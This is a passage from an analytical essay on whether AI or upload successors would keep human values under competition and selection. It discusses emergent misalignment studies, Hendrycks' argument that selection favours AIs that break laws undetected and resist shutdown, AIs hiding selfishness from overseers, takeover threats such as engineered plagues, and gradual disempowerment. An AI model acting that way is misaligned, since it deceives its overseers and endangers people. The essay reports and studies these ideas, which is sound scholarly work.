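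Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested more directly whether preferences motivate AI models. They first confirmed that seven models had coherent preferences, which predicted 94% of held-out choices on average. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and incident reports and to translate Chinese. They told the models that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if their work won a competition. Models that cared about the outcomes might work harder for the ones they preferred. Judges who could not see the incentive favoured the work for the preferred outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. When the researchers instead urged the models to make an effort, the judges favoured the resulting work 76.8% of the time.

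This is evidence against treating choices on a questionnaire as goals. It is weaker evidence that models have no values, because a conscientious translator would do the same work whichever charity benefited. One result even suggests that they do have values. When winning would fund something harmful, the models wrote worse, and the judges chose their work only 40.5% of the time over work done without that incentive. Zhou and Ackerman had picked causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, so this aversion may come from later training rather than from human culture in general.

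### How easily training changes the character

A little training on a narrow subject can overturn a model's values, which suggests the model did not hold them firmly. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*, and Jan Betley and colleagues produced it by training models on insecure computer code. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a similar experiment, in which training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial material raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7%.

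The model's good character may have been shallow, or the model may have learned which human traits tend to occur together. A person who gives reckless advice about other people's savings is often careless or dishonest in other ways, so training a model on such advice may also bring out those other traits. On the second interpretation, the model did inherit human culture, including its examples of bad character. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) gives this interpretation some support. It reports that narrow training worsened behaviour broadly but unevenly, and that a model's internal activity before the training partly predicted how well it would behave on particular questions afterwards.

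The financial experiment also shows that a model can keep its knowledge of a value while its conduct gets worse, because the knowledge survives training but no longer guides the model as it did before. The researchers had found a pattern of internal activity connected with honesty in the original model. Strengthening this pattern in the damaged model raised its score on an honesty test from 46.2% to as much as 79.4%, above the original model's 56.3%, but its rate of misaligned answers fell only to between 20 and 25%.

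### Whether the inheritance would last

Richard Sutton expects AI systems to learn from their own experience instead of human data. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero did this with the game of Go in 2017, learning only by playing against itself. It won 100 games to 0 against the program that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. It rediscovered some of the standard corner sequences that people had worked out over centuries, then replaced some of them with its own. AI systems that learned about society this way might rediscover contracts, because these are useful to almost anyone who trades, but they would have no particular reason to rediscover a verse form such as the limerick.

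An optimist can reply that Go has an exact rule for who won, whereas nobody has such a rule for a good friendship or a fair trial. An AI that worked among people would also keep learning from human society. This reply is good as long as people make up a large part of the AI's world. Once AI systems deal mostly with one another, new systems will inherit human culture only if earlier ones choose to pass it on. Hanson expects that they will, but one of his readers reasonably asks how he knows.

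Rapid change could also break cultural continuity. If each generation keeps 99% of the traits it inherits, only about 37% of the original traits remain after 100 generations. That would take 2,500 years with human generations of 25 years, but only a century with a new generation of AI systems every year, leaving much less time to notice a loss and reverse it.

Hanson can accept this, since he expects human descendants to change greatly too. According to Hanania's *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, Hanson thinks the planet's future rulers are very unlikely to resemble us closely. Hanania himself calls them "our deformed and misshapen descendants". Accepting such change preserves the claim of descent but weakens the optimistic argument, which needs the valuable traits to survive. A long enough series of small changes can eliminate those traits.

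Human culture is changing as well, and Hanson worries that it is drifting in a harmful direction. He argues that in the past there were many small cultures, and those with damaging customs tended to shrink or copy their neighbours. Today a few very large cultures change quickly, and little competition remains to weed out their mistakes. Falling birth rates are his main example. According to The Trajectory, a podcast that interviewed him, he warns that without radical change the present world order will probably collapse and a more adaptive one will replace it.

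If Hanson is right about drift, comparing AI systems only with people today is misleading. A fairer comparison is with what people would value in 2300 if they had never built advanced AI, which might also seem strange to us. But drift doesn't make AI a safer heir, because models learn from the same drifting culture and could make it even more uniform if their answers agree as closely as Huang and colleagues found. Also, calling a culture "adaptive" means only that it is good at lasting, and a choice that makes it less likely to last, such as having fewer children, may still be good for the people who make it.

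### Whether AI would need human diversity

Levy argues that AI systems would have a reason to want us to flourish even if they inherited our methods of learning but not our affection for one another. People who disagree find one another's mistakes, so AI systems that rely on cumulative culture would benefit from minds with different assumptions. They could try to simulate such minds, but using existing ones may be more efficient. They would therefore have a reason to keep people alive and in good enough conditions to pursue questions that interest the AI systems. People would also learn from the AI systems' innovations, which would help us keep up.

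The argument is attractive because it applies even to unaligned AI, as long as the systems want to learn, for whatever purpose. Huang and colleagues' results also strengthen it, since minds that think alike tend to miss the same things.

However, the value of a second opinion depends on its accuracy. Suppose a group of AI systems estimates some quantity, and people estimate it independently with *k* times the error variance. The best weighted average of the two estimates has a variance lower by a fraction 1/(1 + *k*) than the AI estimate alone. Consulting people therefore removes 10% of the variance if *k* is 9, but only 1% if *k* is 99, which may not justify the cost of supporting them. Levy cites evidence that even ignorant dissent can improve a group's decisions, but he agrees that people would contribute more if they did not fall too far behind.

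AI systems might also find diversity in sources other than living people. They could train new systems on different data or consult the enormous written record of human disagreement. Even if living people were a better source, AI systems would need only enough of them to supply the disagreement, perhaps a few thousand well-treated scholars.

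## How competition could remove what makes successors valuable

Even if AI systems or uploads inherit friendship, art and concern for others, they would have to keep these things while competing with successors that had given them up. Bostrom doubts that they could, which is his second objection to the Panglossian view. He leaves sudden catastrophes aside and asks how evolution could keep producing complexity and intelligence while everything we value disappears.

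### The mindless outsourcers

In the first of his two scenarios, people upload their minds and make many copies. As neuroscience advances, engineers learn to isolate single faculties, such as arithmetic or language, and connect them to parts of other minds. An upload that has to do its accounts can then buy time on a specialist arithmetic module instead of maintaining the skill itself. Later it hires a language module to put its thoughts into words and an executive module to run its life. Uploads that prefer to do these things themselves, like people who knit their own cardigans, are less efficient, so the others gradually outcompete them.

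Every purchase makes sense to the buyer, but the economy could end up as a network of modules with no consciousness anywhere in it. Bostrom calls this an "uninhabited society", because it would contain nobody who could benefit from its wealth.

This would happen only if modules worked better in new combinations than in human-like bundles. Bostrom grants that they might not. A mathematics module may have to fit a particular language module, and both may have to fit the executive, in which case the most efficient unit could be about as complex as a person. Firms keep much of their work in-house partly because finding and checking suppliers is expensive, and minds could stay whole for a similar reason. But Bostrom sees no strong reason to count on this. Human minds may be the best design only for brains that nobody can copy and that exchange information slowly, through speech.

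The new combinations must also lack consciousness. Bostrom argues only that they might, and no accepted theory of consciousness could settle the question.

His second scenario, All-Work-And-No-Fun, does not depend on this, since its workers may be conscious but have lost love, humour and play. Bostrom uses the term *eudaemonic agent* for an agent that keeps consciousness and does worthwhile things for their own sake. Both scenarios assume that eudaemonic agents are slightly less efficient than their competitors, and that this small disadvantage is enough for competition to eliminate them.

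### How a small disadvantage adds up

The *replicator equation* is the standard description of how selection changes the make-up of a population. A type's share of the population grows or shrinks at a rate equal to its own growth rate minus the average growth rate. In symbols,

d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = *x*ᵢ(*f*ᵢ − *f̄*),

where *x*ᵢ is the share of type *i*, *f*ᵢ is its growth rate, and *f̄* is the average growth rate of all types, weighted by their shares. A type that grows more slowly than average loses share, even though its numbers are rising.

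Suppose all agents earn 5% a year on what they own. Most are eudaemonic and spend a tenth of their returns on living well, so their wealth grows at 4.5% a year. The rest reinvest everything and grow at 5%. The ratio of eudaemonic wealth to other wealth then falls by 0.5% a year and halves about every 139 years (ln 2 ÷ 0.005). If the eudaemonic agents start with 99 times as much wealth as the rest, the two groups have equal wealth after about 920 years (ln 99 ÷ 0.005), and after another 920 years the rest have 99 times as much.

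The change would be hard to notice at first. The eudaemonic share would fall by about 0.005 percentage points in the first year and take about 480 years to go from 99% to 90%. Software could go through the same process much faster. If its economy grew as much in a week as ours does in a year, the lead would last less than 18 years.

The result depends on whether living well slows growth. If contented agents did better work and earned 5.6% on their wealth, they could spend a tenth of those earnings on living well and still grow at 5.04%, faster than their rivals. Sleep and friendship probably improve people's work enough to make up for the time they take. But selection would preserve only the leisure that didn't slow growth, and agents that wanted more would still fall behind. The example also assumes that agents who value living well insist on doing it now, whereas the AI researcher Paul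 Christiano has argued that selection favours patient agents.

Bostrom distinguishes two ways eudaemonic agents could be outcompeted. They might lose their resources and die out, or they might survive, perhaps in undiminished numbers, while their share of total wealth shrinks. In the example, they are still getting richer when they lose their lead, and by then they own about 10¹⁸ times as much as they did at the start. No economy with finite resources could keep growing like that. Once total wealth stops growing, the average growth rate is zero, so a type that grows more slowly than average must become poorer in absolute terms.

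Bostrom considers a dwindling share a disaster even if the eudaemonic agents survive, because their competitors use space, sunlight and matter that could have served a better purpose. This reasonably describes the loss, but 1% of the stars in our galaxy is still more than a billion, so a future in which eudaemonic agents kept that share could contain far more worthwhile life than the Earth ever has.

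### Why present comforts may not last

People today devote a great deal of time and money to things that do not help them reproduce, yet they have not died out. Bostrom's explanation is that humans are in an *evolutionary disequilibrium*, meaning that our desires suit conditions that no longer exist. A man who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate to sperm banks at every opportunity. Hardly any men do, because evolution gave us desires for sex and for raising children, which until recently were enough to ensure that we reproduced. If technology and society stayed as they are now, Bostrom would expect people to evolve a direct desire for descendants or a strong dislike of birth control.

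Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* gives two further reasons not to generalise from modern life. People are now much richer than they need to be to survive, so they can keep customs that put them at a disadvantage. Technology also changes so quickly that the next stage begins before competition can spread the institutions that suit the current one. If technological progress eventually stops, there will be enough time for competition to spread the institutions that suit the final stage.

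Slow reproduction has also protected us. A couple can have about one child a year, and the child takes well over a decade to mature, but an upload can copy itself almost at once and the copy is already an adult. If the number of copies doubled every week and economic output doubled every four weeks, which is far faster than any economy has ever grown, then after twelve weeks there would be 2¹² = 4,096 times as many copies and 2³ = 8 times as much output. Income per head would have fallen to 8/4,096, or 1/512, of its starting level, so a population that began with 512 times the income it needed to survive would be at subsistence.

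This is an extreme form of the trap that the economist Thomas Malthus described around 1800, in which population growth brings workers back to subsistence. Faster economic growth would only delay that outcome. Even if a civilisation expanded in all directions at the speed of light, its resources would grow only as a power of time, while unlimited copying would make its population grow exponentially. A programme that guaranteed every copy a minimum income would soon go bankrupt.

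Individual uploads could differ from the average. An upload that made no copies and had secure property would be as rich as before. A life at subsistence also need not be miserable. Assadi suggests that competition could give digital minds more joy in their work or more fear of doing it badly. If joy and fear raised output equally, selection would favour neither, but the two worlds would differ enormously by the welfare standard.

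### Play and art as display

The evolutionary disequilibrium cannot explain all of our apparently useless pleasures, because people made art long before they had modern comforts. Another explanation is *costly signalling*. A peacock's tail is good evidence of his health because a sick bird could not grow one. If dancing and poetry also show qualities that are hard to fake, they help the performer win mates and allies, and successors might keep them for the same reason.

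Bostrom doubts that we can rely on this. Many displays in nature exist to attract mates, and uploads would not need mates. Successors may also have more efficient ways to prove their qualities. Lenders already prefer bank statements to expensive watches, and an auditor who could inspect a mind directly might make display pointless. Displays can also use up resources without having any value. Among the Kwakiutl of the American Northwest, rival chiefs competed by destroying their own wealth in public, and successors might similarly burn energy.

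Inspection is probably the most serious of these problems for software. If successors could read one another's code, they might find it easier to trust each other, but they would also lose one of their reasons to make art. However, agents with secrets may refuse to let rivals inspect them, and would still find display useful.

### Whether selection would make AI selfish

Bostrom's scenarios mostly concern uploads, who at least start with human values. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, applies similar reasoning to the AI systems that companies are building. He uses the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals must vary, later individuals must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. AI development meets all three, because companies use many different systems, base new ones on old ones and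 copy whatever succeeds.

Hendrycks then argues that selection will favour selfish systems. If one company tells its AI never to break the law and a rival tells its AI not to get caught, the rival's AI can do everything the law-abiding one can and also commit profitable crimes that nobody will detect. It will tend to earn more, so other companies will copy it. An AI that is hard to switch off is also more likely to keep running. These traits could spread quickly, because a generation of AI systems might last minutes instead of decades.

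Hendrycks expects the mechanisms behind animal cooperation to work among AIs but to leave humans out. People rarely exchange favours with ravens, and AIs much more capable than us would have as little to gain from exchanging favours with people. Kinship would not help either, since we are more closely related to cows than to any AI. In response to Levy's argument that AI systems would value human diversity, Hendrycks agrees that varied groups often make better decisions but points out that adding toddlers to a jury would not improve it.

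He also does not think that unchecked evolution would be good for AIs. Animals in evolutionary arms races spend resources on claws, shells and toxins and often end up no better off than their ancestors. AIs in a similar contest could suffer too, so even someone who cared only about the successors would have a reason to restrain selection.

Hendrycks uses "selfish" very broadly, to describe behaviour that spreads an AI's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the AI intends this. He says that an AI which takes someone's job is often selfish in this sense. The definition would also cover the first spreadsheets, which took work from bookkeepers. Showing that selection favours useful software is much easier than showing that it favours software that seeks power.

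Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, object that Lewontin's conditions cover dogs as well as wolves. People have bred many kinds of dog for obedience and low aggression, and if a dog attacks someone, they often kill it or prevent it from breeding. This is still selection, but it favors meekness. Boudry and Friederich therefore accuse Hendrycks of changing the meaning of "natural selection" partway through his argument. He shows that AI meets the minimal conditions, then draws a conclusion that holds only when nobody directs the process. As long as people decide which systems to develop and release, the traits that spread will depend on what those people want.

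Hendrycks answers that competition leaves developers little choice. Boudry and Friederich respond that flying became ever safer amid fierce competition between airlines, because passengers cared about safety and regulators enforced it. They argue much the same about nuclear power. They admit that AI has many more uses than a reactor, and therefore many more ways to fail. They also admit that its designers do not fully understand how it works, but note that farmers bred useful animals for thousands of years before anyone knew about genes.

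A clever AI might hide its selfishness from its breeders. Boudry and Friederich call this argument nearly circular, because the AI would have to be selfish already, and selfishness is what selection was supposed to explain. However, the initial selfishness could come from human text. Experiments on emergent misalignment found that training on a narrow task can bring out bad traits that a model picked up from such text, and the AI could then protect those traits by hiding them.

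Boudry and Friederich agree with the other side that selection could produce dangerous AI systems if they "go feral", copying themselves and competing for resources without human control. They add that superintelligent AIs would probably plan their own evolution instead of leaving it to blind selection. But selection continues if the planners compete. Bostrom's outsourcers, for example, choose every step deliberately, and those who choose not to outsource are still outcompeted.

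Boudry and Friederich make a strong case against the claim that market competition by itself will make AI power-hungry. They do much less to show that valuable traits would persist, because breeders select for traits that benefit themselves. Farmers, for example, have bred meat chickens that grow so fast that many have trouble walking. If companies choose AI workers for their output, that choice does not protect the workers' enjoyment of life or their consciousness. Passengers avoid unsafe airlines because they could die in a crash, but a customer loses nothing if the software that does her accounts has no inner life.

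### Institutions that no longer need people

Selection also works on firms, states and customs, and there it could harm people even if every AI does exactly what its owner asks. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that these institutions serve human interests fairly well largely because they need people. In the United States, wages and other payments for labour make up about 60% of national income, and consumer spending equals about 70% of it. Governments need people to pay taxes and to serve as soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. Even destructive ideologies need living believers to spread them.

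If AI can do all this work, these limits weaken. A company that insists on human managers loses business to one that uses AI to make decisions faster, and a country that does the same falls behind its rivals. This can happen even if no AI is selfish, so the reply about dogs and breeders does not apply.

Kulveit and colleagues compare such a country to a *rentier state*, which lives on income such as oil revenue and therefore depends less on its citizens. These governments can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite and take less notice of everyone else. Norway is an exception, but it was a democracy long before it found oil. Institutions can therefore outlast the conditions that produced them, at least for some decades. But Norway still relies on its citizens for most of its work, so it does not show what would happen in a country that did not need its citizens' work.

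The possible outcomes resemble Bostrom's two senses of being outcompeted. In *relative disempowerment*, people may be richer than ever but control a shrinking share of the economy. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to many Indigenous cultures in North America, which are in some ways more vibrant than before but marginal within modern states. In *absolute disempowerment*, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until many cannot afford necessities.

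Attempts to help can move the problem elsewhere. If a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people can still buy food, but they depend on a state that no longer needs them. Owning shares may not protect people either. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs.

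*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that gradual scenarios like this one assume that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose power. This assumption is open to question because chip factories and power stations still need human workers, and people who were losing their livelihoods could strike or vote for restrictions while they still had some influence. But they might not see the need in time. Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model in which wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete. Workers would have little reason to resist while their pay was still rising.

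### Taxes, subsidies and a singleton

Bostrom asks what could prevent the bad scenarios if they were likely, though he does not claim that they are. One approach is to stop the more competitive, non-eudaemonic agents from arising. Careful checks could remove almost all errors from copying, but agents also change as they learn, and modules from different minds could combine in unexpected ways. To rule out every such change, a society would have to ban experiments and stay the same forever. Also, some people alive today would gladly copy themselves and give up their leisure to get ahead, and there is no ethical way to remove them.

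He prefers to change the conditions of competition. A complete ban on outsourcing would be expensive, since many tasks are more efficient when outsourced, so he suggests taxing it and subsidising eudaemonic minds. If the two groups in the earlier example are equally wealthy, a government could tax 5% of the returns of the agents who reinvest everything and give the money to the eudaemonic agents. If they invest it, both groups grow at 4.75%. If the eudaemonic agents hold only 1% of all wealth, a tax of 0.1% is enough to equalise growth.

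Without a tax, people who want eudaemonic life to continue would have to pay for it themselves, and Bostrom gives three reasons why this might fail. First, more productive agents could rob the eudaemonic ones or influence governments to pass laws against their interests. Second, eudaemonic agents could change their minds or have offspring with other values. If one in a thousand changed sides each year and none came back, their share of the population would halve in about 690 years, even if both groups grew equally fast. Third, the survival of eudaemonic life is a *public good*, which people can enjoy whether or not they paid for it, so most will contribute too little.

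A single country could not maintain such a tax for long. In the example, its economy would grow at 4.75%, while a rival made up entirely of agents who reinvest would grow at 5%, so the country's economy would halve relative to its rival's about every 277 years. The country might abandon the policy early because it could foresee this decline. Bostrom concludes that only a *singleton*, a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level, could control evolution in the long run, because it would have no external rivals.

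A singleton could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, a lasting alliance of great powers, or even a moral code that nearly everyone accepts and enforces. It might interfere very little in daily life and could tolerate many unconscious machines if they made everyone richer. Bostrom also considers a war between shifting coalitions of both kinds of agent. Some eudaemonic agents might negotiate a place on the winning side and gain permanent protection, but the winning coalition would then be a kind of singleton, and war would have been a destructive way to create it.

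### Three conditions for choosing the future

Assadi asks a broader question about what could prevent an *evolutionary future*, in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. His historical example is the spread of farming. Early farmers were worse fed and less healthy than hunter-gatherers, but they got more food from each piece of land, so their populations were larger and they tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, nearly everyone became a farmer or a farmer's subject, although probably few hunter-gatherers would have voted for it. An evolutionary future could still turn out well, even though nobody chose it.

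He identifies three conditions that could each prevent it.

1. A world government could ban practices that give an advantage but that people do not want.
2. Strong multilateral coordination would let separate powers agree on the same bans. Each would have to know that the others were keeping the agreement, which advanced lie detection might make easier.
3. A strong defensive advantage would let a community ignore more productive neighbours, because they could not conquer it.

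Defence protects only what a community already has. Secure borders could keep eudaemonic agents alive, but other agents could still reach most of the unclaimed resources in space first.

If an evolutionary future is certain when all three conditions are absent, it is at least as likely as all three being absent. Someone who gives each condition a 50% chance, assuming the earlier ones are absent, must put the probability of an evolutionary future at 12.5% or more. To get it below 1%, they would have to give each condition about a 79% chance. Assadi does not defend any particular estimate. The calculation also depends on its premise, which would be false if, for instance, living well helped successors compete as much as it hindered them.

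Advanced AI could make it easier to meet these conditions. Assadi suggests that AI systems could enforce laws without ageing, preserve complex values through error correction, and return to an earlier state if their goals drifted. A civilisation could then keep the same values for as long as it lasted, but someone would have to choose them first.

### The danger of fixing bad values

Bostrom acknowledges that a singleton could increase the risk of a permanent, global, oppressive regime. Tyrannies have ended because the ruler died, a foreign army won or the regime's own soldiers refused to fire. A world government with ageless leaders and AI soldiers would face none of these threats. The argument about gradual disempowerment implies that timing matters, because if a world government formed after AI had replaced soldiers and officials, its citizens would have very little power over it from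 the beginning.

A singleton could make moral mistakes permanent even if its founders meant well. One that formed in 1700 might have preserved slavery forever, and its founders could have believed they were protecting civilisation. Hanson already worries that too few independent cultures remain to expose one another's mistakes, and a singleton might reduce them to one.

How large a risk is acceptable depends on how bad the alternatives are. Suppose the future is worth 100 under a good singleton and 10 under unrestrained competition. If a bad singleton would make the future worth 0, creating a singleton is the better gamble when the chance of a good one is above 10%. If a bad singleton would make the future worth −100, the chance has to be above 55%. Nobody knows these values, but someone who fears permanent tyranny much more than a slow loss of value has good reason to prefer agreements among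 several powers, even though such agreements are easier to break.

Even a good singleton might eventually face competition. Assadi credits Lukas Finnveden with observing that the same problem would return whenever civilisations from different planets met. A civilisation that had spent a tenth of its returns on living well might meet one that had reinvested everything.

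## Whether selection favours patient and altruistic values

The eudaemonic agents in the earlier examples fall behind because they start spending on a good life in the first year. They could instead reinvest everything, as their rivals do, and start living well once the competition is over. If they lose nothing by waiting, selection will not remove them, and the persistence step could hold without taxes or a singleton.

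Paul Christiano made this argument in a 2013 blog post, *Why might the future be good?* He thought people were wrong to assume that competition would gradually eliminate empathy, and he expected the future to be much more altruistic than the present.

### The case for patience

Suppose one agent wants to fill the universe with happy people and another wants to fill it with copies of itself. Both need to survive, gather resources and defend them. The altruist will expand as fast as her rival, or persuade others to help limit expansion, and use her share for happy people later. If she began by making people happy while her rival expanded unchecked, she would soon have few resources left to do it with. Selection acts on what agents do, and these two do much the same things until the altruist starts using her resources to make people happy.

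This requires the altruist to be able to plan backwards from a distant goal, so that she gathers resources because they will be useful and doesn't need an urge to gather them. She must also be able to pass on her values exactly, or her resources will end up with heirs who want something else.

Christiano concluded that selection favours patience, a pattern he called "one of the most solid features of an uncertain future". If two investors start with equal sums and both earn 5% a year, but one saves enough for their wealth to grow by 4% a year while the other's grows by 1%, the first will be about 19 times as rich after a century. He expected the same in families and politics. People who care about the distant future may have more children as a way to influence it, and may work on institutions that will last a century instead of on this year's victories. People's desires about their own near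 future would lose influence, because those who act on them use up their resources early.

The argument also depends on patient people wanting good things. Christiano expected people's long-term preferences to resemble the moral views they profess, and to agree fairly well after reflection. He guessed that a future shaped by everyone's long-term preferences might be ten times worse, by his own standard, than one shaped by his alone, but probably not a thousand times worse. He admitted he was judging mostly from academics and intellectuals, who may be unusual even among people who think about the future.

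### Why animals and organisations behave differently

Evolution has so far produced few patient altruists. Christiano argues that this is because animals don't plan in the required way. A squirrel buries nuts because squirrels with that urge left more descendants, not because it is planning for its great-grandchildren. Humans plan better, but still mostly over the short term.

Reproduction is also an unreliable way to pass on values. Parents who care about the poor cannot make sure that their grandchildren also care about them, because each generation forms its own values.

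Organisations have similar problems. Those that value growth for its own sake expand readily, while those that value it only as a means struggle to grow without compromising their aims. A foundation that outlives its founder has to hire new staff, who gradually pull its values back towards those of the people available for hire.

Machines could remove both limits, since a program can plan over long periods and be copied exactly. The explanation is coherent, but it means that history contains no clear example of what Christiano predicts. Exact copying also does not guarantee stable values, because further training can change them, as it did in the experiments on emergent misalignment.

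### Patient fanatics

The main objection to Christiano is that people can care about the future without wanting it to be good. Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, uses *longtermist* for anyone who cares strongly about the future, whatever they want from it. "Aligned longtermists" roughly share Christiano's values. Others are fanatics, such as ethnic supremacists, who would use their patience to build a future that Christiano would hate.

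Crawford studies these groups with the replicator equation. In his first example there are no fanatics. Aligned longtermists begin as 1% of the population, and their values spread 10% faster than those of the other 99%, who care little about the distant future. He writes that the longtermists reach 5% within 7 steps, where a step could be a year or a decade. This appears to be a mistake. The ratio of longtermists to others has to rise from 1/99 to 1/19, which takes

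ln(99/19) ÷ 0.1 ≈ 16.5 steps.

After 7 steps, they have only about 2%. They would need an advantage of about 24% to reach 5% in that time. The choice of method does not explain the difference, because they need 17.3 steps to reach 5% if the advantage compounds once per step instead of continuously. Crawford's next example, with a 50% advantage, does fit the equation, at roughly 10% after five steps and 60% after ten.

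The error doesn't affect his conclusion, since the longtermists still eventually approach 100% of the population. But it makes their share seem to grow faster than it does. With a 10% advantage, they take about 46 steps to become half the population.

Crawford then adds one group of fanatics. Aligned longtermists again start at 1% and spread at a rate of 1.5. The fanatics start at 0.2% and spread at 1.8, while everyone else spreads at 1. Solving the equation gives these shares:

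| Step | Aligned longtermists | Fanatics | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.2% | 98.8% |
| 5.4 | 11.6% | 11.7% | 76.8% |
| 8.4 | 20.1% | 50.0% | 29.8% |
| 12 | 11.7% | 85.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 | 1.2% | 98.8% | under 0.1% |

The aligned share peaks at about 20% near step 8.4, which agrees with Crawford's graph. By then the fanatics make up half the population, having overtaken the aligned longtermists three steps earlier. An aligned longtermist who tracked only her own group's share would have seen it rise until the peak.

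In this model, the two patient groups together grow from 1.2% of the population to about 70% by step 8.4, and then to nearly all of it. Crawford's example is therefore compatible with Christiano's claim that selection favours patience, but it shows that good values need not benefit from that selection.

The result depends on the fanatics keeping their advantage, which Crawford admits is implausible. He cites Nazism and Maoism as movements that spread fast in times of fear, when people want a simple creed and a strong group identity. Both also lost much of their following within decades. In another of Crawford's examples, which may fit such movements better, ten fanatical groups start with 9.5% of the population each, and aligned longtermists start with 5%. At every step, one fanatical group spreads at a rate of 2 and the other nine at 0.8, and the groups take turns at the higher rate. The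 aligned longtermists spread steadily at 1.5, so one fanatical group is always spreading faster than they are. Yet after ten steps, when each group has had its turn, the longtermists make up about 95% of the population.

A brief surge could still be dangerous if the surging group can make its power permanent while it is ahead. After the first step of this example, that group has about 25% of the population and the aligned longtermists have 8%.

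### Influence, caution and mistakes

A group can also have influence out of proportion to its size. Crawford thinks fanatics are more willing to seize power, break moral rules and silence critics. If each fanatic in his three-group example had ten times the influence of anyone else, the fanatics would outweigh the aligned longtermists from the start. Aligned longtermists may also have advantages, such as better judgement and a willingness to compromise that wins them allies. Crawford does not claim to know which side would gain more. The model can include influence if each group's rate is the rate at which its influence grows, but he acknowledges that nobody knows how to estimate such a rate.

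He also doubts that good longtermists would beat people who care little about the future. Good longtermists know how much is at stake, how badly their plans could go wrong, and that they might reject their present values after more thought. These are reasons to avoid drastic or irreversible acts, and someone who thinks only about the next few years doesn't have them. He gives the example of Donald Trump, who he thinks is probably a short-term thinker, and whose decision to withdraw the United States from the Paris climate agreement could have long-lasting effects.

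The example shows that short-term thinkers can change the distant future, but not that they would push it in a consistent direction for centuries, as patient people try to. The stronger version of the objection is that an impatient group could end the competition early. At step 30 of Crawford's first example, the patient group makes up about 17% of the population. If someone founded an unshakeable dictatorship then, the patient group's slow growth would have been wasted.

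Aligned longtermists might also fail to give an AI their values, or succeed and later discover that those values were mistaken. Fanatics can fail too, but Crawford thinks their failures would not make up for the longtermists' failures, because a future can go badly in many more ways than it can go well. This is plausible when fanatics botch an attempt to build a particular kind of society, since they are unlikely to produce a good one by accident. But some of their failures would help, because if fanatics fail to establish permanent control, other people stay free to try something better.

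Crawford concludes that we should be deeply uncertain whether the future will be good. His objections are strong reasons to doubt Christiano's confidence, but weaker evidence that selection favours bad values.

### Descendants as the goal

Robin Hanson predicts in *On Evolved Values* that, after enough further evolution, our descendants, biological or artificial, will simply and consciously value having more descendants. He describes human values as a mess of habits and desires, which lead to descendants less reliably when conditions change. A mind that knows it wants descendants can work out how to get them in any new situation, so he expects selection to favour this simpler goal over altruism or fanaticism.

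He does not think rules would prevent this. If a community punishes selfishness, its members will learn to please the community, because that is how to have descendants. If a government controls reproduction, they will seek its favour. Kind behaviour could therefore remain common after kindness had disappeared as a motive.

Hanson's example of present altruism is building a useful bridge. If the builder has fewer descendants as a result, and the people or customs that produced the bridge spread less, later generations will have fewer such builders. He thinks the only way to prevent this is to stop evolution or slow it drastically. That would take a strong government over the whole civilisation, and he thinks the civilisation would risk slowly rotting, so he considers it not worth doing. He later added that pursuing descendants might sometimes serve other values too, but he doubts this would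 last.

Christiano's altruist would not build the bridge either if she could do more good by investing the money. So he and Hanson both expect present generosity to decline, but they differ over why successors would want descendants. Christiano's altruist wants descendants who will one day make people happy, whereas Hanson's successors want descendants for their own sake. As long as both groups only expand, they would behave the same way, and selection would not favour either group over the other.

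But selection would not protect the altruists' values either. Fish that colonise dark caves have repeatedly lost their eyes, partly because blindness is no handicap there and damaging mutations can accumulate. A value that makes no difference to behaviour for a million years would be just as unprotected. Altruists would have to devote resources to safeguards against this, and a rival that didn't care what its heirs wanted could put those resources to other uses.

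### What waiting costs

The dispute therefore depends on whether agents can save now and spend on their values later without losing ground to their competitors. *The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) examines a closely related idea, that whatever an unaligned AI does to gain influence over the distant future, a group of humans with similar resources could do something analogous and gain a similar amount. The humans could decide later how to use that influence. If people control 99% of resources and an unaligned AI controls 1%, people can form 99 groups that each do as well as the AI, so they should expect to end up with 99% of the influence.

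Christiano listed eleven ways the assumption could fail, and concluded that it is not strictly true but is a good enough approximation to work with. In one of them, an AI with 1% of resources puts everything into future influence, while people, who hold the rest, use nine tenths of theirs for other things. The AI's 1% competes with only 9.9%, so it gets about 9% of the influence. Christiano thought this would be a one-time loss, since whatever people do invest for the long term can grow as fast as the AI's resources. In a comment on the post, Wei Dai objected that even a one-time loss could mean losing much of the potential value of the universe.

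Other failures occur when one agent is more willing to do harm than the rest. An agent with 1% of the resources might threaten to destroy the world unless it gets half. The majority can't copy this threat, because they want the world to survive. People are also fragile, so an AI that needs no food or clean air could threaten them with an engineered plague.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguished two of these problems in a 2025 talk. In the first, competitors waste resources even though they would all prefer to stop. If one civilisation wants happy people and another wants paperclips, neither gains from a race in which both burn whole galaxies as fuel. They could agree to go slower if each could trust the other.

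The second problem involves what Carlsmith calls "locusts", agents that want to expand and use up resources as fast as possible, with no further purpose. They would burn a galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster, and nobody could offer them a better outcome in exchange for slowing down. They may also face fewer limits on how they expand. If the most efficient workers suffer, an altruist must accept the suffering or fall behind, and she cannot make up for the delay just by being patient.

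Locusts resemble the descendants that Hanson predicts, and Carlsmith likewise suspects that valuing growth for its own sake could be an advantage. He thinks a world of locusts might still have some value, because they would need science and intelligence to build spaceships, and consciousness may turn out to accompany any mind that can model itself. But he thinks unrestrained competition could plausibly be very bad, and that the best futures would require people to prevent or limit locusts, despite the dangers of giving anyone the power to do so.

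### A race that never ends

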